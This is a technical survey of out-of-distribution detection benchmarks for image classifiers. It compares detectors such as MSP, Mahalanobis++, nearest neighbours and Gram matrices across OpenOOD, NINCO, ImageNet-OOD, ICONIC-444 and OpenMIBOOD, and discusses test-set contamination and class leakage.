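The standard OpenOOD tests draw their ID images from the same source as the training data, so they don't measure whether a detector wrongly rejects known classes in an unfamiliar style. The full-spectrum tests add images with covariate shift to the ID test set, and the detector should accept these too. The added images come from ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (ImageNet classes in other styles) and ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs).

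On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods was more than 10 points lower in the full-spectrum test than in the standard one. MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD data and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD data. The order of methods changed again. GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the classifier's gradients, trailed MSP by 3.1 points on near-OOD data in the standard test but led it by 1.9 in the full-spectrum test.

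MOS, which trains the classifier on groups of related classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Training on heavily altered images also helped. The best detector reached 69.66% with AugMix, one such training scheme.

Rejecting an image of a known class in a new style may be useful if the classifier would have mislabelled it. The ResNet-50 labelled only 54.35% of the full-spectrum ID images correctly, and the rejected images include some of these errors. The full-spectrum score measures whether a detector ignores style, not whether it prevents errors.

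### CLIP and DINOv2

Zhang and colleagues also compared a network trained only on ImageNet-1K with two that had much broader training, CLIP and DINOv2. All three used the same ViT-Base design. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and needs a linear classifier trained on its features.

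CLIP was much better than the ImageNet network on far-OOD data, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 was better in every test. Both networks may already have learned from images of the outlier classes, as with the ImageNet features in the one-class tests.

### The standings on ImageNet in 2026

The original Mahalanobis detector was close to chance on ImageNet near-OOD data. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces part of the problem to the length of the feature vectors, which correlates strongly with the score. Outliers with short vectors scored as normal. Scaling every vector to unit length made them detectable and brought the features closer to the Gaussian shape the formula is based on. The paper reports that this version beat nearest neighbours in every case tested.

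Lee and Kang's results agree. They ran the detectors on 11 public ImageNet networks with OpenOOD's outlier sets, and Mahalanobis++ had a higher average AUROC than nearest neighbours on all 11, even though they gave nearest neighbours an advantage by choosing its $k$ on the test sets. Their results for MSP and nearest neighbours on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 were within 0.7 points of the original ones.

The table gives near-OOD AUROC in percent, averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO. The two ResNet-50 rows differ only in how the network was trained.

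| Network | MSP | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.44 | 66.17 | 69.29 |
| ResNet-50, first version | 76.01 | 71.48 | 72.27 |
| ResNet-50, second version | 72.58 | 71.51 | 80.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.52 | 74.74 | 81.32 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 85.26 | 88.16 | 91.10 |
| Average of all 11 | 77.17 | 76.05 | 79.93 |

Training the ResNet-50 with a new recipe moved Mahalanobis++ from 3.7 points behind MSP to 8.3 points ahead. The nearest-neighbour detector beat MSP on near-OOD data for six of the 11 networks. OpenOOD used the ResNet-50 trained with the old recipe, one of the five networks where MSP was ahead, so the nearest-neighbour detector's poor ranking in OpenOOD partly reflects the choice of network.

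ConvNeXtV2-B's high scores call for some caution. Its public weights come from training on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's classes, so the model had probably been trained on many of the "unknown" classes.

On far-OOD data, the averages were 85.24% for MSP, 89.66% for nearest neighbours and 92.28% for Mahalanobis++. VarRatio, a score that Lee and Kang built from the same class distances, did better, with 81.98% on near-OOD and 93.82% on far-OOD data. Yet at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, VarRatio accepted 60.38% of near-OOD images, compared with 73.23% for MSP.

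On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD order was different. Averaged over six network designs, MSP scored 78.06%, nearest neighbours 78.00% and Mahalanobis++ 75.38%. A distance rule can therefore rank higher or lower against other detectors on ImageNet than on CIFAR, and the reversal in OpenOOD doesn't show that distances stop working on large, varied datasets.

Combining two distance-based scores has added little on CIFAR-10, the easiest benchmark. *COMBOOD* (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) combines a nearest-neighbour score on the last features with a Mahalanobis score on the highest and lowest values entering each activation layer. Its near-OOD AUROC was 91.13%, half a point above nearest neighbours alone.

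Newer detectors built on CLIP are hard to compare with these results because many papers use other outlier sets. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. One of its baselines is NegLabel, which flags an image that matches a list of unrelated words better than it matches the ID class names. With a large CLIP network, NegLabel averaged 94.77%, slightly below the 95.12% that Djurisic and colleagues reported for ASH with a ResNet-50 on the same four sets. Unlike ASH's classifier, NegLabel needs no ImageNet training images. Some of these older sets also contain ImageNet classes, so such a small gap is weak evidence that ASH is the better detector.

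Papers also disagree about which datasets count as near-OOD. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) includes OpenImage-O, NINCO and ImageNet-O, but leaves out SSB-hard. This choice can greatly change a detector's average. In Lee and Kang's results for the first ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour detector scored 62.99% on SSB-hard, 79.97% on NINCO and 86.89% on OpenImage-O. Replacing SSB-hard with OpenImage-O would raise its near-OOD average from 71.48% to 83.43%.

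Despite CLIP's broad training, detectors based on it may not work well outside everyday photographs. On one task from an industrial image dataset, Krumpl and colleagues found that CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones, and that CLIP classified only 20.34% of the ID images correctly from the class names. *OODBench* (2026) tests larger vision-language models such as GPT-4o, but it measures whether they answer correctly on OOD images, not whether they flag them, so its results can't be used to rank the models as detectors.

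## NINCO and other audits: known classes hidden among the outliers

ImageNet-1K has 1,000 classes, so a photograph collected for some other purpose can easily show one of them. If that photograph is used as an outlier, a detector that accepts it is right, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 images from each of the usual ImageNet outlier sets and found that in some sets, more than half showed an ImageNet object.

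This contamination takes two forms, and Krumpl and colleagues give an example of each. In categorical contamination, an outlier class overlaps with an ID class, as "hayfield" does with ImageNet's "hay". In incidental contamination, an ID object happens to appear in an outlier image, such as an airplane in a photograph of the sky. Benchmarks for object detection have the same problem. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) found dining tables, a known class, in supposedly OOD images whose labels listed only the spoons, glasses and food on them.

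### What contamination does to a score

Suppose that a share $c$ of the outliers really belong to known classes and score like ID images. A perfect detector ranks every true outlier above every ID image, but comparing a hidden ID image with another ID image is a coin toss. Its measured AUROC is therefore

$$(1-c)\cdot 1 + c\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1-\tfrac{c}{2}$$

At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the perfect detector also accepts 95% of the ID images hidden among the outliers, so its FPR95 is $0.95c$ instead of zero. The table applies both formulas to the shares Bitterwolf and colleagues found. With 400 images per set, the largest shares are accurate to within about five percentage points.

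| Outlier set | Images with ID objects (%) | AUROC of a perfect detector (%) | FPR95 of a perfect detector (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 70.3 | 56.5 |
| Species | 57.0 | 71.5 | 54.2 |
| SSB-easy | 53.4 | 73.3 | 50.7 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 79.2 | 39.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 97.6 | 4.7 |
| iNaturalist | 2.5 | 98.8 | 2.4 |

In Lee and Kang's tests, nearest neighbours on the first ResNet-50 scored 79.97% on NINCO but 62.99% on SSB-hard, and contamination may explain part of the gap. If SSB-hard's true outliers were as difficult as NINCO's, contamination alone would lower the score to $0.584\times79.97+0.416\times50=67.5\%$, which would account for 12.5 of the 17 points between the two sets.

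Contamination can change the order of detectors, because one detector may flag a known object in an unusual setting as OOD while another does not. If every detector treated the hidden ID images like ordinary ID images, contamination would only shrink the gaps between detectors. Let $A$ be a detector's AUROC on the true outliers, $B$ its AUROC on the hidden ID images, and $c$ the fraction of the OOD test set that is actually ID. The measured AUROC is then $(1-c)A+cB$. With $c=0.4$, a detector with $A=90\%$ and $B=50\%$ scores 74%, while a worse detector with $A=85\%$ and $B=70\%$ scores 79% because rejecting known objects raises its measured AUROC.

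Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the in-distribution images from their samples and measured the detectors again. False-positive rates fell, and the detectors' ranking changed.

### Cleaner test sets

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is a replacement for test sets that have known classes among their outliers. It contains 5,879 images from 64 classes that do not overlap with any ImageNet-1K class. Every candidate image was inspected by eye and discarded if it contained an ID object. The class labels let a user see which kinds of outlier a detector misses. NINCO also comes with "unit tests", which are simple synthetic images that any detector should flag.

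Zhang and colleagues report that OpenOOD's CIFAR tests leave out 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlaps with CIFAR classes. Removing whole shared classes, as in OD-test, eliminates images labelled with those classes but misses a car parked in an image labelled as a street scene.

The ID test set also contains errors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. Two annotators judged each image using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They found that 962 images showed an ImageNet class, 980 were too ambiguous to settle, and 655 were real outliers, such as a Denison barb (an aquarium fish) labelled as an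 electric ray.

These 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, so they would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by less than one point. FPR99 is much more sensitive to them. To accept 99% of the 50,000 images, a perfect detector has to accept 155 of the mislabelled ones. If the mislabelled images score like the test outliers, it will also accept about 24% of the test outliers.

The 655 images are very hard to detect as outliers. No combination of network and detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues tried had an FPR95 below 51%. Human checkers had mistaken every one of these images for a known class, so the selection favours difficult cases. ImageNet's training images went through the same checks and probably contain similar mistakes, in which case the networks learned to treat some outliers like these as known.

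### ImageNet-OOD: new classes with a familiar look

Removing ID objects does not remove differences in how two collections look. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, tried to build a test of semantic shift with as little covariate shift as possible. They took outliers from ImageNet-21K, whose makers collected images in the same way as for ImageNet-1K, and removed classes in several steps:

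1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes, along with every broader or narrower category in WordNet, the dictionary of concepts behind ImageNet's labels. "Frozen dessert" goes because it can include ice cream, an ID class.
2. They removed everything under "organism", where the hierarchy is unreliable. WordNet does not place cattle under "herbivore", for example.
3. They removed classes that differ from ID classes only at a level of detail a classifier might never learn. A network that separates dogs from vehicles may have learned "animal", and then a cat is arguably a known class in a new form.
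4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from ImageNet's by eye, which excludes pairs such as violin and viola, and another six hours removing mislabelled images.

The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. Because of the second step, it cannot be used to test whether a detector flags new animals or plants, although ImageNet-1K has many animal classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues also suspect that ImageNet-OOD and NINCO have some covariate shift, since neither takes its images from ImageNet-1K.

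The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. Max-Logit uses the largest logit as its score. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main ID directions, and ASH-B is a version of activation shaping. The last column uses the restyled images from ImageNet-R as the ID images.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD |
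|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trailed it slightly on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors tested beat MSP by even one point. Every detector is below 50% in the last column, which means that they usually ranked a known object in an unfamiliar style as more OOD than a new object in a familiar style.

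Yang and colleagues tested whether the gains were lost simply because ImageNet-OOD's images are closer to the ID data. They grouped images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured in the features of a network trained on other photographs. At the same distance, ViM and two other detectors still responded more strongly to the change of style than to the new classes. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident in the right label, but ViM went from rating the picture as more ID than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images to rating it as more ID than only 61.6%.

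Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so they expected an AUROC near 50% on every dataset. This held for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors flagged blurred images as OOD and treated noisy ones as ID. The detectors' formulas are not at fault, since random features still carry information about blur and noise, but the result shows that a detector can separate such images without any knowledge of the classes.

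Max-Logit's small lead came from ImageNet images that the classifier had mislabelled, to which Max-Logit gave more ID-like scores than MSP did. The two methods ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. Giving mislabelled images more ID-like scores helps when the task is to find new classes, but hurts when it is to catch the classifier's errors, where MSP led by 2.8 points.

These tests used the original Mahalanobis detector and no transformers. The finding that newer detectors add almost nothing therefore does not apply to later combinations such as Mahalanobis++ on the second ResNet-50, which clearly beat MSP on near-OOD data.

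### A class left in the training data

A benchmark can also label a class as an outlier when the network was trained on it. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than guessing, for a detector tested on scanned documents. The detector switched off parts of a network, recorded how the features changed, and applied a Mahalanobis score to those changes. The documents labeled as outliers were memos, but the network had been trained on a "memo" class and the detector had been fitted on data that included memos, so it was correct to score them as familiar.

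After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the same detector scored 91.1%. The Mahalanobis score on ordinary features rose from 55.5% to 93.7%, and the nearest-neighbour score rose from 63.4% to 92.4%.

A leaked class can have an AUROC well below 50%. If each of ten equally sized ID classes is treated in turn as the outlier under a fixed score, the ten AUROCs must average 50%, because for any two classes, the probabilities that each outranks the other add up to 100%. Tightly clustered classes will usually fall below that average and scattered ones above it. When Balachandran deliberately leaked five CIFAR-10 classes on a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis AUROC averaged 47.9%, with 25.1% for cars and 72.9% for cats.

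The proposed test for a leak compares two kinds of detector on the network's features:

1. Train a linear classifier on labelled examples to separate the ID images from the supposed outliers. A class the network has learned should be easy to separate, with an AUROC of at least 95%.
2. Fit the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors on ID data alone. If the better of the two stays below 65%, the split is suspect.

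In trials on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two network designs, the test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean splits. The leaked class was cats in both misses, which fits the argument above because a scattered class can score above 65% even when it has leaked. A more reliable check is to remove the suspect class from the data used to fit the detector and see whether the score rises sharply. On the 20 leaked splits, the better detector scored between 25% and 78% when that data included the class, and between 81% and 100% when it didn't.

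Balachandran then audited 24 standard pairs of ID and outlier datasets. The test flagged one pair, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. Balachandran judged this a false alarm. The linear classifier scored 95.3% and the better detector 63.5%, both close to the thresholds, and a transformer scored 91.9% on the same pair. The audit could hardly have found a real leak, because testing on a separate dataset does not put the outliers into the fitting data.

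A contaminated pair can still pass. CIFAR-10 with STL-10 as the outliers passed, although nine of STL-10's ten classes are also in CIFAR-10. A perfect detector of new classes would score only 55% by the formula above, with $c=0.9$. The better detector scored 80.3% on the ResNet-50 and 76.7% on the transformer, so it must have flagged many known animals and vehicles because of how STL-10 pictures look.

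### Held-out classes that overlap the normal data

Leaving a class out of training does not guarantee a meaningful test. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse of the one-class protocol, in which nine classes are normal and the tenth is the outlier. If the tenth lies in the middle of the other nine, a distance-based detector will rank its images as more normal than many normal ones.

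They measured this overlap with a leakage index, the average share of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours that belong to a different class:

$$L = \frac{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_m}{mk}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images, and $n_i$ is how many of the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $i$ belong to another class. With ten equal classes mixed at random, the index would be about 90%. The table compares the index with the share of tests, over three detectors and ten held-out classes, in which AUROC fell below 50%. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The codes come from a variational autoencoder trained on the normal classes.

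| Dataset | Input | Leakage index (%) | Tests with AUROC below 50% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | pixels | 24.3 | 3 |
| FashionMNIST | codes | 23.5 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 76.1 | 43 |
| CIFAR-10 | codes | 78.9 | 50 |
| Imagenette | pixels | 78.2 | 43 |
| Imagenette | codes | 83.6 | 50 |

Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because it would help on some held-out classes and hurt on others, and users do not know in advance which kind of outlier will appear. The averaging argument predicts an even split, as seen on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, when removing one class barely changes the score.

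The index separates FashionMNIST from the two photograph datasets, but it does not explain the two FashionMNIST rows, where codes gave slightly less leakage and many more inversions. The problem also depends on the features. Bergman and colleagues reached an average AUROC of 71.7% with ImageNet features in the same nine-against-one test on CIFAR-10. Ascárate and colleagues did not try those features.

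The leakage index does not detect Balachandran's kind of leak. On the 52 CIFAR trials, it separated leaked from clean splits with an AUROC of 52%, where chance is 50%, because images of a trained class cluster together and so have neighbours of the same class.

### Pretraining on the outlier classes

Contamination and leaked classes usually make detectors look worse than they are, but pretraining can make them look better, as it may have done with ImageNet features in the one-class tests. A network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has probably seen most of NINCO's "unknown" classes with their labels, because 55 of the 64 overlap with that dataset. Results on those 55 can be compared with results on the other nine. ImageNet-OOD does not allow this comparison, because all 637 of its classes come from ImageNet-21K. The overlap does not affect the results of Yang and colleagues, because their networks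 were trained only on ImageNet-1K.

The two errors can occur in the same test. If the ID images hidden in SSB-hard scored like other ID images, no detector could exceed 79.2% on SSB-hard, or a near-OOD average of 89.6% across SSB-hard and NINCO. Yet Mahalanobis++ averaged 91.10% with ConvNeXtV2-B, a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so it must have ranked many of the hidden ID images as OOD. The network may have learned during pretraining to distinguish SSB-hard's classes from the ImageNet-1K classes they overlap with, or the known objects may be too small in those images to affect the score.

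## ICONIC-444: one industrial dataset with graded difficulty

In January 2026, Krumpl and colleagues published ICONIC-444, a dataset made for OOD detection. They photographed the ID objects and most of the outliers themselves, with one machine. The dataset has 3,132,406 images in 444 classes. Of the classes, 387 are kinds of food, such as nuts, grains and pasta, and 57 are other objects, such as glass, stones and coins.

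The machine is a prototype of an industrial sorter. Objects slide down a chute and fall past a camera in front of a blue light, and software crops an image of each one. A real sorter has to keep the good food and reject everything else, including objects it wasn't trained on.

### Four tasks and four groups of outliers

| Task | ID classes | Training images | Near-OOD classes | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) |
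|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 7 | 9,400 | 380 | 95.53 |
| Wheat | 12 | 83,200 | 375 | 94.72 |
| Kernels | 29 | 365,300 | 358 | 96.38 |
| Food-grade | 324 | 291,600 | 63 | 94.31 |

The near outliers are all the food classes the task leaves out. For the Food-grade task, these are mostly damaged items, shells and spoiled products. The other groups are the same in every task. The far group has 51 non-food classes, and the extreme group has photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures. The synthetic group has 25 kinds of generated images, such as noise and stripes, which imitate camera faults and corrupted data.

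Krumpl and colleagues grouped the outliers by content, whereas OpenOOD grouped its ImageNet outliers by how well detectors did on them. All 22 detectors they tested had a lower average AUROC on the near group than on the far group, although grouping by content did not guarantee that the near group would be harder.

### What a shared camera removes

The ID images and the near and far outliers have the same lighting, background and camera, so a detector can't separate them by the differences between photo collections that made CIFAR-10 against SVHN so easy. It could still use such differences to detect the extreme outliers, because their photographs have no blue background.

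The machine recorded one class at a time, so a change in lighting between sessions could still have revealed a picture's class. To check, Krumpl and colleagues replaced the almonds with plain blue and trained a classifier on the altered pictures. Its accuracy was 18.81%, compared with about 14% for random guessing among seven classes. It got exactly the same accuracy on the original pictures, which suggests that it predicted the same class for every picture. The test compares only ID classes with each other, so it doesn't rule out a background difference between almonds and the outliers.

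Image size could also give outliers away. The original crops range from 256×256 to 1024×1024 pixels, depending on how large the objects in a class can be, and Krumpl and colleagues resized them all to 256×256 for their experiments. Shrinking an image changes its fine detail, so outliers from a class with larger crops could look different for that reason alone. The paper does not report a test of this.

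Contamination is very low. People who had not worked on the collection inspected 144 images from every class and found 25 unexpected objects among 63,936 images, or 0.04%. By the formula for hidden ID images, this error rate would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by only 0.02 points. But nobody could check the wheat varieties by eye, so those labels depend on the suppliers.

### The Gram-matrix detector

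*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) introduced the detector that did best on ICONIC-444. The detector checks whether activity throughout the network is normal for the predicted class. If the network labels an image "dog" but its inner layers respond in a way they never did to dogs in the training images, the image is probably OOD.

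Each layer of a convolutional network has several channels, and each channel gives one number for every position in the image. Put these numbers in a matrix $F_l$ with one row per channel. The Gram matrix of layer $l$ measures how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places:

$$G_l^{p} = \left(F_l^{p}\,(F_l^{p})^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

The powers apply to each number separately. The plain Gram matrix has $p=1$, and higher powers give more weight to strong activations. Sastry and Oore used every power from 1 to 10.

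The detector records the lowest and highest value of each matrix entry over the training images that the network assigned to each class. For a new image, it looks up the ranges for the predicted class and measures how far each value $v$ falls outside its range:

$$\delta(v)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \min\le v\le\max\\ (\min-v)/|\min| & \text{if } v<\min\\ (v-\max)/|\max| & \text{if } v>\max\end{cases}$$

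Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1) at three positions. With $p=1$, the Gram matrix has 5 and 10 on the diagonal and 2 off the diagonal. If the training ranges for these values are 2–6, 4–8 and 3–8, the deviations are 0, 0.25 and 0.33, which add up to 0.58.

The final score adds up the layer totals $\delta_l$, each divided by its average over held-out ID images:

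$$s(x)=\sum_l \frac{\delta_l(x)}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]}$$

A high score means the input is OOD. The method needs no outliers for tuning. To save time, Sastry and Oore summed each row of the matrix and compared the sums instead of the individual entries, which changed the results by less than half a point.

The matrix may not be essential. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) replaced it with the largest activation in each channel and got slightly better detection on average, so the comparison with ranges may matter more.

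DEEL's *Gram method*, a guide to a software version of the detector, points out that those ranges widen as the training set grows. If a range comes from $n$ training images, a new image from the same source falls outside it with probability $2/(n+1)$, because its value must be the lowest or highest of $n+1$. This probability is about 0.2% for 900 images and 0.016% for 12,600, roughly the averages per class in the Food-grade and Kernels tasks. When the ranges are wide enough, many ID and OOD images score zero, so the score can't separate them. DEEL's version uses quantiles instead of the extremes.

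### The ranking on ICONIC-444

Krumpl and colleagues ran 22 post-hoc detectors on two small networks, a ResNet-18 and a compact transformer called CCT. They trained each network three times per task. The table gives percentages averaged over all tasks, networks and training runs.

| Detector | Near AUROC | Far AUROC | Extreme AUROC | Near FPR99 | Far FPR99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 88.13 | 94.03 | 99.99 | 54.59 | 36.89 |
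| OpenMax | 86.50 | 90.45 | 95.18 | 80.23 | 80.28 |
| ViM | 85.53 | 93.57 | 97.12 | 66.79 | 56.64 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.32 | 92.47 | 96.32 | 65.54 | 57.85 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.33 | 87.75 | 92.19 | 68.30 | 58.31 |
| MSP | 79.90 | 85.90 | 81.02 | 87.78 | 82.50 |
| ASH-S | 78.92 | 85.70 | 75.31 | 83.09 | 74.63 |
| ASH-B | 64.45 | 66.32 | 56.08 | 95.60 | 92.57 |

Nearest neighbours on features beat MSP by 4.4 points on ICONIC-444's near-OOD data, but trailed it by 4.9 in OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test. Activation shaping fell even further, and ASH-B, the version OpenOOD's code uses by default, came second to last on near-OOD data.

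For 15 of the 22 detectors, AUROC was lower on the ordinary photographs in the extreme group than on the far group, even though the photographs lack the blue background. Most of these 15 base their scores on the classifier's outputs, and a classifier trained on pictures of food can still assign high confidence to a landscape.

The winning Gram-matrix detector's improvement over its own earlier results is harder to interpret, because Krumpl and colleagues used different code from Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues report near and far AUROCs for the detector of only 58.66% and 71.73% on CIFAR-10, and 61.70% and 79.71% on ImageNet-1K. Krumpl and colleagues used a version from *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024), which studied detectors on classifiers trained with wrong labels. According to that paper's supplement, OpenOOD's version performed poorly,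 so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues rewrote it to follow the original and read every layer.

With correct labels, the rewritten detector reached 94.45% on CIFAR-10. This figure is flattering because it is the median over seven outlier sets for the best of several trained networks. Still, three of those sets (MNIST, SVHN and Textures) are also in OpenOOD's far group, where the old code averaged 71.73%. Much of the apparent improvement on ICONIC-444 may therefore come from the change in code. Running the rewritten detector on OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K test would help settle this.

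### What AUROC hides

The Gram-matrix detector had an AUROC of 88.13% on near outliers, but it accepted 54.59% of them at the threshold that accepts 99% of ID images (FPR99). On far outliers, its AUROC was 94.03% and its FPR99 was 36.89%. With that threshold, a sorter fed 100,000 good items and 1,000 non-food objects would throw away 1,000 good items and let about 370 of the objects through. With the 95% threshold, it would let only about 200 through but throw away 5,000 good items.

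On the Almond task with a ResNet-18, the Gram-matrix detector accepted 90.6% of wood pellets and 57.6% of cigarette butts at the 95% threshold, though neither looks anything like food.

FPR99 also changes the ranking of detectors. OpenMax had the second-best AUROC on near outliers but only the thirteenth-best FPR99. It accepted 44.06% of near outliers at the 95% threshold and 80.23% at the 99% threshold, so a few badly scored ID images must have loosened the threshold. FPR99 estimates are less precise for the Almond task, where only about 27 ID test images lie beyond the 99% threshold.

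Averaging over the four groups can also mislead. Krumpl and colleagues sorted their results by average FPR99, which puts ATS in second place. ATS, which all three of them helped to develop, adjusts the softmax temperature for each image using the network's internal activations. It accepted only 2.25% of extreme outliers but 80.76% of near ones. A food-sorting system is unlikely to encounter landscape photographs, so the near and far results matter more for that use.

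### Why the order might change

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that pictures of single objects on a plain background give a network compact, well-separated features, which suit detectors that measure distances or ranges. They think the more scattered features from ImageNet's varied scenes favour methods such as ASH and ReAct.

In feature space, the distance between classes relative to the spread within them was 3.67 on ICONIC-444 and 1.31 on ImageNet-1K. ReAct relies on outliers producing lower and more uneven activations than ID images. This happens on ImageNet, but on ICONIC-444 the two activation patterns largely overlap, so ReAct has little difference to detect.

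These measurements fit the explanation but don't test it directly, because they compare two datasets using two different networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. A direct test would change only the background or the variety of the images. Krumpl and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis.

Their own results also conflict with the idea that compact features are enough to put distance methods ahead. They measured the compact features on the Food-grade task, where ASH, ReAct and DICE, which prunes the classifier's last layer, began to beat nearest neighbours, ViM and the Mahalanobis detector. The number of classes may matter more than how compact the features are, since Food-grade, with 324 classes, is the task closest to ImageNet in this respect. The Gram-matrix detector kept its lead on all four tasks.

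### More classes and larger networks

Detection generally improved on ICONIC-444 as the number of classes rose, whereas in OD-test and OpenOOD it mostly got worse as the ID data became more varied. Krumpl and colleagues contrast the ICONIC-444 result with earlier ImageNet results by Huang and Li, who found more false acceptances with more classes.

The tasks differ in more than the number of classes. Almond has by far the fewest training images, and when Krumpl and colleagues reduced its training set further, both classification and detection got worse. The near outliers also change from task to task. The far outliers stay the same, but as the ID classes include more kinds of food, the network may learn features that also help to identify non-food objects. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that a network trained without dogs learned little that separates dogs from cats. The results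 show that more classes need not make detection harder, but they don't show that adding classes makes it easier.

The ICONIC-444 paper tests larger networks only on the Almond task, with six detectors. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in percent. "Pretrained" means the network was trained on ImageNet first.

| Network | Gram matrices | ViM | Nearest neighbours | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-P, trained from scratch | 91.42 | 62.21 | 83.77 | 73.14 |
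| ConvNeXt-P, pretrained | 93.57 | 93.17 | 90.60 | 87.71 |
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 93.91 | 94.65 | 92.34 | 87.16 |
| ViT-S/16, pretrained | 93.41 | 84.73 | 80.60 | 83.40 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 92.77 | 86.82 | 88.71 | 78.87 |

Pretraining mattered more than model size. It raised ViM's score on ConvNeXt-P by 31 points, and the much larger ViT-B/16 did worse than the pretrained ConvNeXt-P with all four detectors. The ranking of the detectors also varied between models, with nearest neighbours falling behind MSP on ViT-S/16.

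For the Gram-matrix detector, pretraining the ConvNeXt-P hardly changed AUROC on the far group (94.75% without, 94.08% with), but raised FPR95 from 22.44% to 40.16%. Among the small networks, the detector's average FPR99 on the ResNet-18 was less than half that on CCT. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues had found a larger gap on their datasets, where the detector's AUROC on CCT was often below 50%.

Almond is also the task where CLIP-based detectors did poorly. One of them, MCM, had an AUROC of 22.94% on the extreme group, so it usually ranked an ordinary photograph as more ID than an almond.

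### The same comparison on medical images

ICONIC-444 covers one machine and one kind of work. Krumpl and Avenhaus are also affiliated with Kestreleye, the company that provided the project's infrastructure. A separate group's results on medical images can help check whether the ranking holds in another specialised field.

*OpenMIBOOD* tests 24 post-hoc detectors on three ID datasets. MIDOG has small crops of cells from tumour slides, PhaKIR has video frames of surgical instruments in gallbladder operations, and OASIS-3 has brain scans of healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. The near outliers include other tumour types, other instruments and brains with strokes. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in percent. *OpenMIBOOD* did not test the Gram-matrix detector.

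| Detector | MIDOG | PhaKIR | OASIS-3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 91.84 | 97.11 | 99.46 | 96.14 |
| ViM | 62.67 | 81.14 | 98.40 | 80.74 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 63.21 | 76.48 | 96.15 | 78.61 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.63 | 55.44 | 97.66 | 71.58 |
| ASH | 56.02 | 40.17 | 76.52 | 57.57 |
| MSP | 55.90 | 50.16 | 53.50 | 53.19 |

Feature-based detectors did best here too, but their lead varied by dataset. The nearest-neighbour detector beat MSP by 44 points on the brain scans but by only about five on the surgical images.

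The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector's winning score is probably too high. The detector learns its layer weights partly from outliers, which *OpenMIBOOD* took from the same datasets as the near-OOD test images, so this is a two-dataset evaluation. The detector also did much worse on a tumour type imaged with the same scanner at the same institution as the ID data, which suggests that it was mainly detecting changes of equipment. The near group of ICONIC-444 is designed to exclude such clues.

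The detectors rated some far outliers as more in-distribution than the ID images. On PhaKIR's far group, which contains bowel polyps and eye operations, nearest neighbours scored 37.75% and MSP 32.51%. One ID class is "No-Instrument", and the classifier assigned polyp images to it with more confidence than it had on real ID images. A polyp image with no instrument in view arguably fits that label, so the low scores may be partly due to a flaw in the test.

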